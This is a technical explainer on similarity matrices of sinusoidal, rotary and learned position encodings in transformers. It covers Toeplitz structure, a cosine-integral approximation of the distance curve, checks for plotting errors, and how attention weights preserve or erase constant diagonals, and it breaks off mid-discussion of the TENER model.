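# Similarity matrices of sinusoidal and rotary position encodings: telling built-in patterns from learned ones

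## Position encodings, similarity matrices and constant diagonals

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector. Its central operation, attention, does not account for token order by itself, so designers supply the order through a position encoding, a vector or transformation that depends on the token's position. The two best-known fixed encodings are the sinusoidal encoding of the original transformer and the rotary encoding (RoPE), which most open-weight language models now use.

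Researchers often use a heatmap to see what a model does with position. They take one vector per position, compute the similarity of each pair, and plot the results as a square grid of colours. Very often the heatmap shows a bright line from the top left corner to the bottom right, with colours that fade as the distance from the line grows. Sometimes this pattern appears because the model has learned to treat nearby words as more relevant than distant ones. But the sinusoidal formula produces the same pattern without any model, and other mechanisms that involve no learning produce something close to it. Anyone interpreting such a heatmap therefore has to work out which part of the pattern comes from training.

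### Attention and word order

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most later models kept. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score between positions i and j is the dot product of query i and key j, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by its row's total, giving positive attention weights that sum to one in each row. The output at position i is the average of the values, weighted by row i. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The original model had eight heads per layer, each with queries and keys 64 numbers wide.

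Before the softmax, the model also divides all scores by the square root of the query width. If the components of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has a variance equal to the width, and very large scores make the softmax's gradients almost zero. The division changes the scale of a score matrix but not its pattern.

A model that generates text from left to right must not attend to later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the score between query i and key j to minus infinity whenever j is greater than i. The softmax then gives those positions a weight of exactly zero, so a heatmap of the attention weights is blank above the main diagonal.

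Without a mask, nothing in this procedure depends on order. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same three output vectors in a different sequence. *Positional Information*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, proves this for any reordering of any input. The chapter also tests it on a four-head layer with eight random vectors. Shuffling the input gave the same numbers as shuffling the output, to within about one part in ten million, which is rounding error. *Position Information in Transformers* (Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze, 2021) extends the result to a whole unmasked transformer, because the remaining operations treat each position separately.

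The causal mask breaks the symmetry because the first token attends only to itself, while the tenth attends to ten tokens. A masked model therefore has some access to position even without an encoding, though a small model may gain little from it. In the textbook's experiment, a two-layer model without an encoding, trained on 128-byte stretches of text, reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 11.6, the same as a table of byte-pair frequencies. The same model with rotary encoding reached 7.3.

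### Similarity matrices and the Toeplitz property

A similarity matrix is a table whose entry (i, j) is the dot product or the cosine similarity of the vectors at positions i and j. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors; as the monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out, it lies between −1 and 1, with 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The choice matters. If the vectors at a few positions are unusually long, a dot-product heatmap shows stripes along those rows and columns, and a cosine heatmap removes them. On the other hand, the main diagonal of a cosine matrix is 1 for any set of vectors whatever, since each vector is parallel to itself. A bright main diagonal alone is therefore no evidence of anything. (In a matrix of queries against keys this does not hold, because the query and the key at one position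 are different vectors.)

A Toeplitz matrix has the same value all the way along each diagonal, so that entry (i, j) depends only on i − j. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, build their analysis of position encodings on this property, and note that 2N − 1 numbers are enough to specify an N × N matrix of this kind. Here is a 4 × 4 example:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
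|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The table has sixteen entries but only four different values, one for each distance. If the 0.77 between positions 0 and 1 were changed to 0.85, the matrix would no longer be Toeplitz, although few people would spot the difference on a colour scale.

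Having constant diagonals and fading with distance are separate properties. Swapping 0.77 and 0.29 throughout the table leaves the matrix Toeplitz, but similarity then falls, rises and falls again with distance. A matrix can also fade away from its main diagonal at a different rate in every row, in which case it isn't Toeplitz.

Matrices from real models rarely have exactly constant diagonals, so Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, measure how close they come. Their statistic, the Toeplitz fit or R², is the share of the variance among the entries that the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix explains. That matrix has each entry replaced by the mean of its diagonal. An R² of 1 means that the diagonals are exactly constant, but not that similarity falls with distance, so anyone who reports R² also needs to report how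 similarity changes with distance.

### The sinusoidal formula

Vaswani and colleagues give each position i a vector of width d, the same width as the token vectors, and fill it with pairs of sines and cosines:

PE(i, 2m) = sin(i · ω_m)

PE(i, 2m+1) = cos(i · ω_m)

ω_m = base^(−2m/d), with base = 10,000

The index m numbers the pairs from 0 to d/2 − 1. (The original paper calls this index i, which here denotes a position.) The first pair has frequency 1 and repeats every 2π positions, a little over six tokens. Each later pair is slower than the one before by a constant factor, and in the original model, where d is 512, the slowest repeats about every 60,600 positions. The base sets how far apart the fastest and slowest frequencies are.

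A width of 4 gives two frequencies, 1 and 0.01. Position 0 gets the vector (0, 1, 0, 1) and position 1 gets (0.84, 0.54, 0.01, 1.00). The 4 × 4 table above is the cosine-similarity matrix of the first four such vectors, computed without any text, weights or training. Its diagonals are constant because the similarity of two sinusoidal vectors reduces to a sum of cosines that depends only on the distance between their positions.

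The model adds this vector to the token's embedding (the learned vector for the word itself) once, before the first layer, and all later layers receive the sum. Vaswani and colleagues chose the formula because they hypothesized that it would let the model easily learn to attend by relative position, since for any fixed offset the encoding of the later position is a linear function of the encoding of the earlier one. The constant diagonals do not depend on whether this hypothesis about training is true.

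### The rotary formula

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, use the same kind of frequencies in a different place. RoPE adds nothing to the embeddings. It splits each query and each key into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair m, at position i, by the angle i · ω_m:

(x, y) → (x cos(i · ω_m) − y sin(i · ω_m), x sin(i · ω_m) + y cos(i · ω_m))

The frequencies are again base^(−2m/d), where d is now the width of a single head. With a base of 10,000 and a head width of 64, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest takes about 47,000 tokens for a full turn. The values are not rotated. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings*, an early explanation of the method, points out that the sinusoidal scheme adds a term to each coordinate, while the rotary scheme multiplies and mixes coordinates in pairs and must do so at every layer.

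Implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. Of the two that EleutherAI prints, one pairs neighbouring coordinates and the other pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. Recomputing scores from a trained model's weights requires the same pairing as the code that trained the model.

For a given query and key, the rotated score depends on the two positions only through their difference. A sinusoidal model has a table of position vectors with a single similarity matrix, but a rotary model has no position vectors, so any "RoPE similarity matrix" depends on the choice of queries and keys. If every position has the same query and the same key, the score matrix is exactly Toeplitz. In real text, queries and keys differ between positions, so the values along each diagonal vary with the content. Rotation preserves vector lengths, as *Higher-Dimensional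 Rotary Position Embedding* (2026) notes, so cosine similarity divides by the same lengths before and after rotation.

Su and colleagues also list "decaying inter-token dependency" with distance among RoPE's properties. This is a stronger claim than dependence on distance and needs its own argument. It is relevant to many kinds of model, since *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes RoPE as a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

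### Learned position embeddings

A third scheme uses learned vectors instead of a formula. Models such as BERT and GPT-2 have a table with one row per position, which starts as random numbers and is trained along with the rest of the weights. The model adds row i to the embedding of the token at position i, as it would a sinusoidal vector. Vaswani and colleagues tried both learned and sinusoidal encodings and found nearly identical results in translation.

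In an untrained table of position embeddings, the rows are independent and random. At width 768, their cosine similarities are typically within about 0.04 of zero, so the similarity matrix has a bright main diagonal and faint noise everywhere else. Any bands that later appear around the diagonal come from training.

Bands do appear in learned position tables. Wennberg and Henter multiplied the position tables of several released language models by their own transposes and arranged the resulting matrices by the models' age, which was also the order of their performance. The diagonals became visibly more constant from the oldest model to the newest. In the ALBERT family, R² rose between version 1 and version 2, which had trained for longer, and average scores on five language-understanding benchmarks improved too. These comparisons show that training can produce constant diagonals without a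 formula that imposes them. They do not establish that constant diagonals cause good performance, because the finished models may differ in other ways. BERT's heatmap also shows signs of undertraining beyond position 128, a flaw that a formula would not produce. Wennberg and Henter connect it with BERT's two-stage training schedule, which used short texts first and long ones later.

They then checked whether the pattern also appears in attention scores. In ALBERT's first layer, they replaced every word embedding with the average over the vocabulary, which removes differences in content but keeps the effect of position. The score matrices of all twelve heads still had roughly constant diagonals, and in selected heads the scores peaked at short distances.

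### Four sources of a pattern

A diagonal pattern can come from the encoding formula, the causal mask, the data or training, and a heatmap from a working model may show the effects of all four at once.

The formula produces the built-in pattern, which is present whatever the weights are. How much is built in depends on the scheme. The formula fully determines the similarity matrix of a sinusoidal table. RoPE guarantees that the score for a fixed query and key depends on the distance between them, and a learned table guarantees nothing. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, describe most position schemes as a human-designed prior that nearby words matter more. If they are right, a heatmap showing this prior is evidence about the designers' choice, not about language.

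The mask is easier to overlook, because it affects more than the blank triangle. When small random weights produce the attention scores, all permitted scores are nearly equal. Each output is then close to the plain average of all values so far, and neighbouring positions average almost the same tokens. If the values are independent random vectors with mean zero, the averages over the first a and the first b tokens (a smaller than b) have a cosine similarity of about √(a/b). That is 0.71 between the 10th and the 20th token and 0.95 between the 100th and the 110th. The heatmap therefore brightens toward the diagonal even though the model is untrained and has no position encoding. The matrix is not Toeplitz, because tokens ten positions apart have different similarities at different places in the sequence.

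Data can produce bands because neighbouring words belong to the same phrase and topic. These bands depend on the text, so shuffling the tokens disturbs them but does not change the formula or the mask. The effects of data cannot be fully separated from those of training, because untrained embeddings of related words are no more alike than those of unrelated words, so topical similarity mostly appears after training.

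A learned pattern appears with trained weights but not in untrained baselines. For example, a head in which every token attends to its predecessor produces a bright line one step below the main diagonal. A rotary head produces that line consistently only if its weights align queries and keys in a particular way. Training can also weaken a built-in pattern. Gu and colleagues trained small transformers to count certain words in a sequence, a task in which position is irrelevant, and RoPE did nearly as well as no encoding. They attribute this to the model's ability to reduce the positional signal, though accuracy figures alone cannot confirm that explanation. If they are right, the absence of a band in a trained rotary model may also be a result of training.

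## Computing the similarity matrix of sinusoidal encodings

The similarity matrix of a sinusoidal table depends only on the width d and the base, so anyone can work it out on paper. If a heatmap of the bare table doesn't match the calculation, there is an error in the code or the plotting.

### From sines and cosines to distances

At position i, pair m of the encoding holds the numbers sin(i · ω_m) and cos(i · ω_m). At position j it holds sin(j · ω_m) and cos(j · ω_m). The pair's contribution to the dot product is

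sin(i · ω_m) sin(j · ω_m) + cos(i · ω_m) cos(j · ω_m)

By the angle-difference formula of trigonometry, this equals cos(ω_m(i − j)). Adding up all d/2 pairs gives

PE(i) · PE(j) = Σ cos(ω_m(i − j)), with m running from 0 to d/2 − 1

The result depends only on the difference between the two positions. This proof appears in *TENER* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2019), a paper on named entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, companies and places in a text.

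Each sine and cosine pair is like a clock hand of length 1. At position i, hand m points at angle i · ω_m, and the dot product of the same hand at two positions is the cosine of the angle between them. Moving both positions by ten places turns the hand by the same amount at each, so the angle between them stays the same.

Dividing the sum by the number of pairs gives the average cosine, which is the distance curve:

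g(Δ) = (2/d) Σ cos(ω_m Δ), where Δ is the distance between the two positions

### Properties of the matrix

The matrix is exactly Toeplitz for any width, base, or list of frequencies, as long as each frequency has both a sine and a cosine. This pairing makes the diagonals constant, while the wide range of frequencies makes the similarity fade with distance. If every frequency were 1, the diagonals would still be constant, but the similarity would keep oscillating between −1 and 1 as the distance grew.

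On the main diagonal every cosine is 1, so the dot product of a position vector with itself is d/2. Every position vector therefore has length √(d/2), which is 16 at the original transformer's width of 512. Because the lengths are equal, cosine similarity is the dot product divided by d/2, and heatmaps of the two measures differ only in the numbers on the colour bar.

No other whole-number distance reaches d/2. That would require every hand to complete a whole number of turns, and the hand with frequency 1 never does so at a whole-number distance, because π is irrational. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study of how transformers can search graphs, uses this strict maximum to construct an attention head that attends exactly ℓ places back. The head turns every key's position vector forward by ℓ places. The key ℓ places back then matches the query's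 position vector and scores d/2, and every other key scores less. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant widens this small lead, so that key gets almost all of the attention weight.

The matrix is also symmetric because cos(−x) = cos(x), so a token three places to the left is exactly as similar as one three places to the right. Yan and colleagues consider this a handicap for finding names, since the words before "Inc." usually belong to a company's name, while the words after "in" are more likely to be a place or a time. The position vectors contain the direction, but their dot product discards it. To restore it, Yan and colleagues compute the attention scores using a vector of sines and cosines of the signed distance, in which the sine terms change sign with the direction.

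If the table is written as a matrix P with one row per position, the similarity matrix is PPᵀ. This matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, because for any vector v with one entry per position, vᵀPPᵀv is the squared length of Pᵀv and cannot be negative. Its rank is at most d, because P has only d columns. For 2,048 positions at width 512, at least 1,536 of its eigenvalues are therefore zero. Comparing a set of vectors with itself cannot produce a negative eigenvalue, so a clearly negative one usually means that the matrix compares two different sets, such as queries and keys.

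These properties hold for the raw encoding table. A model multiplies position vectors by query and key weights before comparing them, and those weights can remove all of these properties.

### A worked example with eight dimensions

With d = 8 and base 10,000, the four frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The table lists the cosine for each frequency at distances 0 to 6, with the sum and average of the four cosines at each distance.

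| Distance | ω = 1 | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.01 | ω = 0.001 | Sum | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.49 |
| 4 | −0.65 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.78 | 0.95 |

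Position 6 is more similar to position 0 than position 1 is. Nearly all of the variation in similarity comes from the fastest sine-cosine pair, which repeats every 6.28 positions. The two slowest pairs together contribute almost exactly 2 across these positions.

At distance 63, the fastest pair has made 10.03 turns and the next has made 1.003, so both are almost back where they began. The sum is 3.79, higher than at any shorter distance except zero. A heatmap of this encoding therefore shows stripes about six positions apart, inside broader bands about 63 apart. The stripes follow from the formula, though someone who saw them in a small model might well mistake them for a pattern learned from the data.

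### Why more dimensions smooth the ripples

At width 8 the fastest pair has a quarter of the total weight. At width 512 it has 1/256, and its neighbours have nearly the same frequency as it does: 0.965, then 0.931, and so on down. These pairs complete their first turn at distances of about 6.3, 6.5 and 6.8. Their peaks therefore fall at slightly different places, and the further out one looks, the more evenly the peaks of some pairs cover the troughs of others. Here is the distance curve at three widths, all with base 10,000:

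| Distance | d = 8 | d = 64 | d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.44 |

At width 64, the large ripple shrinks to a rise of 0.002 between distances 5 and 6. At width 512, the values fall at every step from distance 1 to distance 6, although the last drop is too small to show at two decimals.

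In the last row, width 64 gives a noticeably higher value than width 512. The cosines cancel only while the pairs are spread evenly around the circle. At width 64 the two fastest frequencies are 1 and 0.75, so at distance 25 they are a whole turn apart and back in phase. Beyond that, groups of pairs can line up by coincidence. At distance 100, seven of the eight fastest cosines happen to be positive, though one would expect them to roughly cancel. At width 512 the two fastest frequencies don't come back into phase until distance 178, and the ripples that follow are smaller because each pair has less weight. Extra width therefore makes the curve smoother and keeps it smooth over longer distances, but no finite width removes the ripples entirely.

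### The distance curve as an integral

For a wide encoding, an integral can replace the sum and show how the curve depends on the base. Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) derive this integral for rotary scores in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, which requires assuming that all pairs contribute equally on average. The sinusoidal table doesn't need this assumption because each pair contributes exactly one cosine.

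Write b for the base and x for m divided by the number of pairs. As the number of pairs grows, x runs almost continuously from 0 to 1 and the average becomes

g(Δ) ≈ ∫ cos(Δ · b^(−x)) dx, from x = 0 to 1

Now change the variable from x to the frequency θ = b^(−x), which runs from 1 down to 1/b. Since dx = −dθ / (θ ln b), the integral turns into

g(Δ) ≈ (1 / ln b) ∫ cos(Δθ) / θ dθ, from θ = 1/b to 1

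The factor 1/θ appears because the frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so there are as many pairs with frequencies between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.1 and 1. Substituting u = Δθ then gives the integral of cos(u)/u from Δ/b to Δ.

That integral has no expression in elementary functions, but mathematicians have a standard name for it. The cosine integral Ci(x) is minus the integral of cos(u)/u from x to infinity, so its derivative is cos(x)/x. Scientific software libraries include it. In these terms,

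g(Δ) ≈ [Ci(Δ) − Ci(Δ/b)] / ln b

Two facts about Ci make the formula readable. For large x it is close to zero, oscillating with a height of about 1/x. For small x it is close to 0.577 + ln x, where 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. If the distance is well above 1 and well below b, then Ci(Δ) is nearly zero and Ci(Δ/b) is nearly 0.577 + ln Δ − ln b, which gives

g(Δ) ≈ 1 − (ln Δ + 0.577) / ln b

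The similarity falls logarithmically with distance because the frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. At distance Δ, pairs with frequencies below about 1/Δ have hardly turned and still contribute nearly 1, while faster pairs have gone round at least part of the circle and contribute about zero on average. The share of slow pairs is therefore about 1 − ln Δ / ln b, where b is the base. Loveland and colleagues calculate that with base 10,000, each doubling of the distance lowers the similarity by about 0.075. They give values of 0.51 at distance 50 and 0.26 at distance 500.

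A larger base stretches the curve. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real*, who propose an extension of rotary encoding, trained their models with base 10,000 on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and then raised the base to 500,000 for further training on texts of about 32,000. The integral gives these values for the two bases:

| Distance | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
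| 10 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The logarithmic formula matches the base-10,000 column to within 0.01 for distances from 10 to 1,000. It gives 0.94 at distance 1 and −0.06 at distance 10,000, so it is unreliable at both ends of the range. The base has little effect on the similarity between neighbouring tokens, but at distance 1,000 the larger base more than doubles it.

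The integral also shows what becomes of the ripples in a very wide encoding. Its slope is

[cos(Δ) − cos(Δ/b)] / (Δ ln b)

While Δ is small compared with b, the second cosine is almost 1, so the slope is negative nearly everywhere and about zero at each multiple of 2π. The curve now has nearly level stretches instead of ripples. It drops steeply from Δ = 1 to 5, stays almost level from 5 to 7, and drops again. At whole-number distances, it decreases at every step until about 0.29b, which is 2,900 positions for base 10,000.

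### Where the curve turns negative

At long distances Ci(Δ) is practically zero, so the sign of the distance curve depends only on Ci(Δ/b). The cosine integral is negative for small arguments and first reaches zero at 0.6165. The curve therefore turns negative near 0.62b, which is about 6,200 positions for base 10,000 and about 308,000 for base 500,000. It reaches its lowest point at 1.57b (about −0.05 for base 10,000) and becomes positive again at 3.38b.

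Liu and colleagues describe the same curve as "positive and decaying" and derive two properties of rotary attention from it. This description holds for the lengths at which they train but not in general, since the curve is negative between 0.62b and 3.38b and rises after 1.57b. The integral is 0.04 at a distance of 4,096 with base 10,000 (0.41b) and 0.16 at a distance of 32,768 with base 500,000 (0.07b). With base 10,000 and texts of 8,192 tokens, it would fall to −0.02 at the far end. To keep the integral positive over a whole text, the base has to be at least 1.6 times the text's length.

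Their derivation also states the claim for the finite sum, as a strict inequality with no limit on distance or width. The eight-dimensional example contradicts this at distance 91, far below 0.62b, where its four cosines are −0.99, −0.95, 0.61 and 1.00, which add up to −0.33. A few lines before the phrase in question, they describe the expected score more accurately as "almost monotonically decaying". Yan and colleagues had plotted the sum six years earlier and noted that it tends to decrease, but not monotonically.

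The formula printed in *Beyond Real* omits the division by ln b on its right-hand side. For base 10,000, this makes the values about nine times too large, though their signs are right. In practice, the negative values are only slightly below zero, so "close to zero" describes them better than "dissimilar".

### Checking a plot for faults

The quickest check is that every row of the table has length √(d/2), up to rounding. If the lengths vary, the most likely cause is a mistake in the exponents. If the code gives every coordinate j its own exponent, −j/d, instead of one exponent per pair, the sine and cosine of a pair have different frequencies, so their squares no longer add up to 1. At width 8, the first pair would then have a squared length of 1.48 at position 2 and 0.36 at position 3.

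The next check is whether the largest and smallest entries on each diagonal are equal, apart from rounding error. If they differ but the vectors have the correct lengths, the cause may be low numerical precision. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in training, cannot store 257 and rounds it to 256. If the code computes positions in that format, positions 256 and 257 get identical vectors and a similarity of 1, whereas the formula at width 512 gives 0.97. Another possible cause is that someone extracted the vectors after the model added the token embeddings to them.

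A table can pass both checks and still follow a different formula than expected. Zhu and colleagues number the frequencies from 1 instead of 0, which makes the fastest frequency b^(−2/d) instead of 1. At width 512 this frequency is 0.965, so the difference is easy to miss. At width 8 it drops to 0.1, and the sum at distance 3 becomes 3.95 instead of 1.96. Comparing a few entries with a hand calculation shows which formula the table follows.

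Mean-centring is harder to spot, since many analysis tools apply it by default. One form, used in the Pearson correlation, subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates. This distorts the comparison because the variance across the coordinates of a sinusoidal vector is small at early positions and large at late ones, an observation that Dufter and colleagues credit to Li and colleagues (2019). The average of the squared coordinates is always 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 minus the square of the mean, and the mean changes with position. In the eight-dimensional example, the cosine similarity of neighbouring positions is 0.88 everywhere, but their Pearson correlation is 0.75 for positions 0 and 1 and 0.87 for positions 3 and 4. The start of the text then looks special in the plot only because of the choice of statistic.

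(Li and colleagues regarded the uneven variance as harmful and proposed multiplying every position by a constant k of more than 1,000. The diagonals stay constant under this change, but the similarity of neighbours becomes g(k), which for a wide encoding with base 10,000 is below 0.19. Most of the visible band disappears.)

The other form of centring subtracts the average vector over all positions, as principal component analysis does. Positions in the middle of the window are closer to that average than positions at the ends. For 100 positions at width 512, the main diagonal of the centred dot-product matrix, divided by d/2, therefore falls from about 0.5 in the corners to about 0.36 in the middle. The entries for the most distant pairs fall slightly below zero, although the formula gives at least 0.44 for every pair in the window. Recomputing the matrix from the uncentred vectors removes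 both effects.

Even a correct matrix can mislead if the window is short. Over 100 positions with base 10,000, half of the pairs turn by less than one radian, which raises every entry, and the lowest similarity is about 0.44. Plotting software usually stretches its colours from the smallest value to the largest, so 0.44 gets the darkest colour and looks like no similarity. In a window of 1,000 positions, the same value would get a middle shade. Fixing the colour scale from −1 to 1 makes different windows comparable. Plotting g(Δ) as a line is also useful, and it doesn't require the full matrix because the diagonals are constant and the first row contains every value. For base 10,000, 7,000 positions are enough to see the curve go below zero.

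## Checking what survives of the sinusoidal pattern inside a model

The similarity matrix of the sinusoidal encodings alone has constant diagonals. Inside a model, token content obscures this pattern with noise, and the query and key weights can destroy it.

### Four terms in an attention score

Write p_i for the position vector at position i and c_i for the content vector, which in the first layer is the token's embedding. The model computes queries and keys from the sum c_i + p_i, and the score depends on the query weights W_Q and the key weights W_K only through their product M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, a d × d matrix. Leaving out the division by the square root of the head width, the score is

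(c_i + p_i)ᵀ M (c_j + p_j) = c_iᵀMc_j + c_iᵀMp_j + p_iᵀMc_j + p_iᵀMp_j

Only the last term, position–position, can produce the built-in diagonals. Suppose every position holds the same token, with content c. The first term is then constant. The second becomes cᵀMp_j, which depends only on the column and produces vertical stripes, while the third depends only on the row and produces horizontal ones. A striped matrix of either kind has constant diagonals only if all its entries are equal. The horizontal stripes disappear from the attention weights, because adding the same number to every entry in a row does not change its softmax, but the vertical stripes remain. In real text, the first three terms also vary with the words.

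Gu and colleagues likewise attribute the Toeplitz part of absolute encodings to the position–position term alone. Their working hypothesis is that this term is Toeplitz, and they suggest sinusoidal encodings as a check. The matrix of dot products between the bare sinusoidal vectors is Toeplitz, but it usually stops being Toeplitz when M is inserted between the vectors.

The size of the mixed terms has to be measured. Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, plotted all four terms for a trained BERT and found that the two mixed ones looked uniform. They also argued that words and positions have too little in common to share a single M. Their design drops the mixed terms and gives positions separate weights. It averaged 84.5 on a standard set of language-understanding tasks, against 83.0 for a BERT trained the same way. The design also treats the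 special symbol at the start of each text differently, so the separate weights may not account for the whole gain.

### What the weights do to one frequency

Take a single frequency ω, so that p_i = (sin ωi, cos ωi). If M is the identity matrix, the position–position term is cos ω(i − j), as in the bare table. If M is diag(1, 0), it keeps the sine and discards the cosine, and the term becomes

sin(ωi) sin(ωj) = ½ cos ω(i − j) − ½ cos ω(i + j)

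The first half is Toeplitz, and the second is constant along the anti-diagonals, which run from bottom left to top right and where i + j is fixed. With ω = 0.5, the main diagonal was previously all 1s and now starts 0, 0.23, 0.71, 0.99.

Every 2 × 2 matrix is a weighted sum of four simple ones, each with its own effect:

| Part of M | Rows | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0), (0, 1) | cos ω(i − j) |
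| Quarter turn | (0, 1), (−1, 0) | sin ω(i − j) |
| Sign flip | (1, 0), (0, −1) | −cos ω(i + j) |
| Swap | (0, 1), (1, 0) | sin ω(i + j) |

The identity and quarter turn give constant diagonals, while the sign flip and swap give constant anti-diagonals. With several frequencies, M can also multiply the sine of one pair by the sine or cosine of another. A product such as sin(ω_m i) sin(ω_n j) is a sum of two waves whose crests are steeper or flatter than the diagonals, so it never adds a Toeplitz component.

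### The condition for constant diagonals

Let R be the matrix that moves every position vector one place forward, so that p_{i+1} = R p_i. Zhu and colleagues construct such a matrix for any shift by placing one 2 × 2 rotation per frequency along its diagonal. If M commutes with R (MR = RM), the position–position term is exactly Toeplitz, and in a text of more than d tokens no other M makes it so.

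Written as an equation, the Toeplitz property is

p_{i+1}ᵀ M p_{j+1} = p_iᵀ M p_j

The left side equals p_iᵀ RᵀMR p_j, so we need p_iᵀ(RᵀMR − M)p_j = 0 for all i and j. Since R is a rotation, RᵀR is the identity. The requirement therefore holds if M commutes with R, because then RᵀMR = RᵀRM = M.

For the other direction, any d consecutive position vectors are linearly independent when the frequencies all differ and lie between 0 and π, as they do in the sinusoidal formula. These vectors span the whole space, so the expression is zero for all of them only if RᵀMR = M. Multiplying on the left by R gives MR = RM.

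R turns each pair by a different angle, so a matrix that commutes with it cannot mix pairs. Within pair m it can contain only an amount a_m of the identity and an amount b_m of the quarter turn. That leaves two free numbers for each of the d/2 pairs, or d in total, while an unrestricted M has d². At width 512 this is 512 out of 262,144. The resulting score is

Σ [a_m cos ω_m(i − j) + b_m sin ω_m(i − j)]

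The distance curve therefore returns only if all the a_m are equal and all the b_m are zero, so constant diagonals are not enough. For example, the head that Zhu and colleagues built to attend ℓ places back has perfectly constant diagonals, but its brightest diagonal is ℓ steps from the main diagonal.

Head width adds another limit. In the original transformer, W_Q and W_K are 64 columns wide, so M has rank at most 64, and a commuting M uses two of those dimensions for each pair it keeps. A head with exactly constant diagonals can therefore use at most 32 of the 256 frequencies, so no single head can reproduce the full matrix of the bare table.

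The original transformer paper only hypothesized that a model would easily learn to attend by relative position. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents this as a consequence of R. The condition above confirms that suitable weights exist, but they make up a very small part of the space of possible weights, so their existence doesn't show that training finds them easily.

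### How much a random projection keeps

Before training, the entries of W_Q and W_K are usually independent random numbers with mean zero. The sum of M's squared entries is then spread evenly, on average, over all d² dimensions. The commuting matrices span d of those dimensions, so they account for an average of 1/d of the total, or about 0.2% at width 512.

This is a share of the weights, and it equals the share of the heatmap only if the text is long enough for every frequency to complete many cycles. In a shorter window, the low-frequency pairs barely change, and a random M turns them into gentle slopes across the heatmap. A left-to-right slope is partly a slope in i − j, so it adds to the Toeplitz fit. For width 512 and base 10,000, the expected Toeplitz part is about 13% of the expected variance over 100 positions and about 7% over 1,000. Individual random heads will vary around these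 values. An R² of 0.1 in a short window is therefore not evidence of training, but random weights normally produce values far below 0.95.

Clean diagonals after projection are good evidence of training only if the weights started out random in this ordinary sense. Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, describe weights that did not. They noticed that in trained vision transformers, which treat image patches as tokens, M often has clearly positive diagonal entries. (In language models the pattern was less clear, and the entries were often negative.) They then gave untrained models a similar M, made of 0.7 times a random matrix plus 0.7 times the identity. The random part averages out, and the identity commutes with R, so the expected scores are proportional to d·I + PPᵀ. This calculation assumes that M has full rank, which a real head can only approximate.

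The attention maps of these untrained models already had a strong diagonal and somewhat resembled those of a model trained on ImageNet, a large image collection. Part of the main diagonal's brightness comes from content, because the term d·I is each token's content matched with itself. After training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, the models with the special starting weights and sinusoidal encodings reached 91.4% accuracy. Accuracy was 88.7% when random position vectors replaced the sinusoids. It was 87.4% with sinusoids but ordinary starting weights, so the sinusoids were of little use without starting weights that preserved their pattern.

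### TENER and the loss of distance

Yan and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the projection can destroy the sinusoidal pattern. They inserted each of two random matrices between the position vectors and plotted the dot product again, and the curves had "no clear pattern". They concluded that the transformer's attention loses information about distance.

Two random matrices show what happens in an untrained layer. A trained layer may preserve the constant diagonals better. Wennberg and Henter found roughly constant diagonals in ALBERT's first-layer scores, which shows that training can produce an M that preserves them. However, ALBERT also learns its position vectors, so training could adjust the vectors and the weights to each other, whereas a model with fixed sinusoids can adjust only the weights.

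TENER, the model that Yan and colleagues proposed for finding names, avoids the problem through its vector of signed-distance sines and cosines, here written r(i − j):

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j + q_i · r(i − j) + u · k_j + v · r(i − j)

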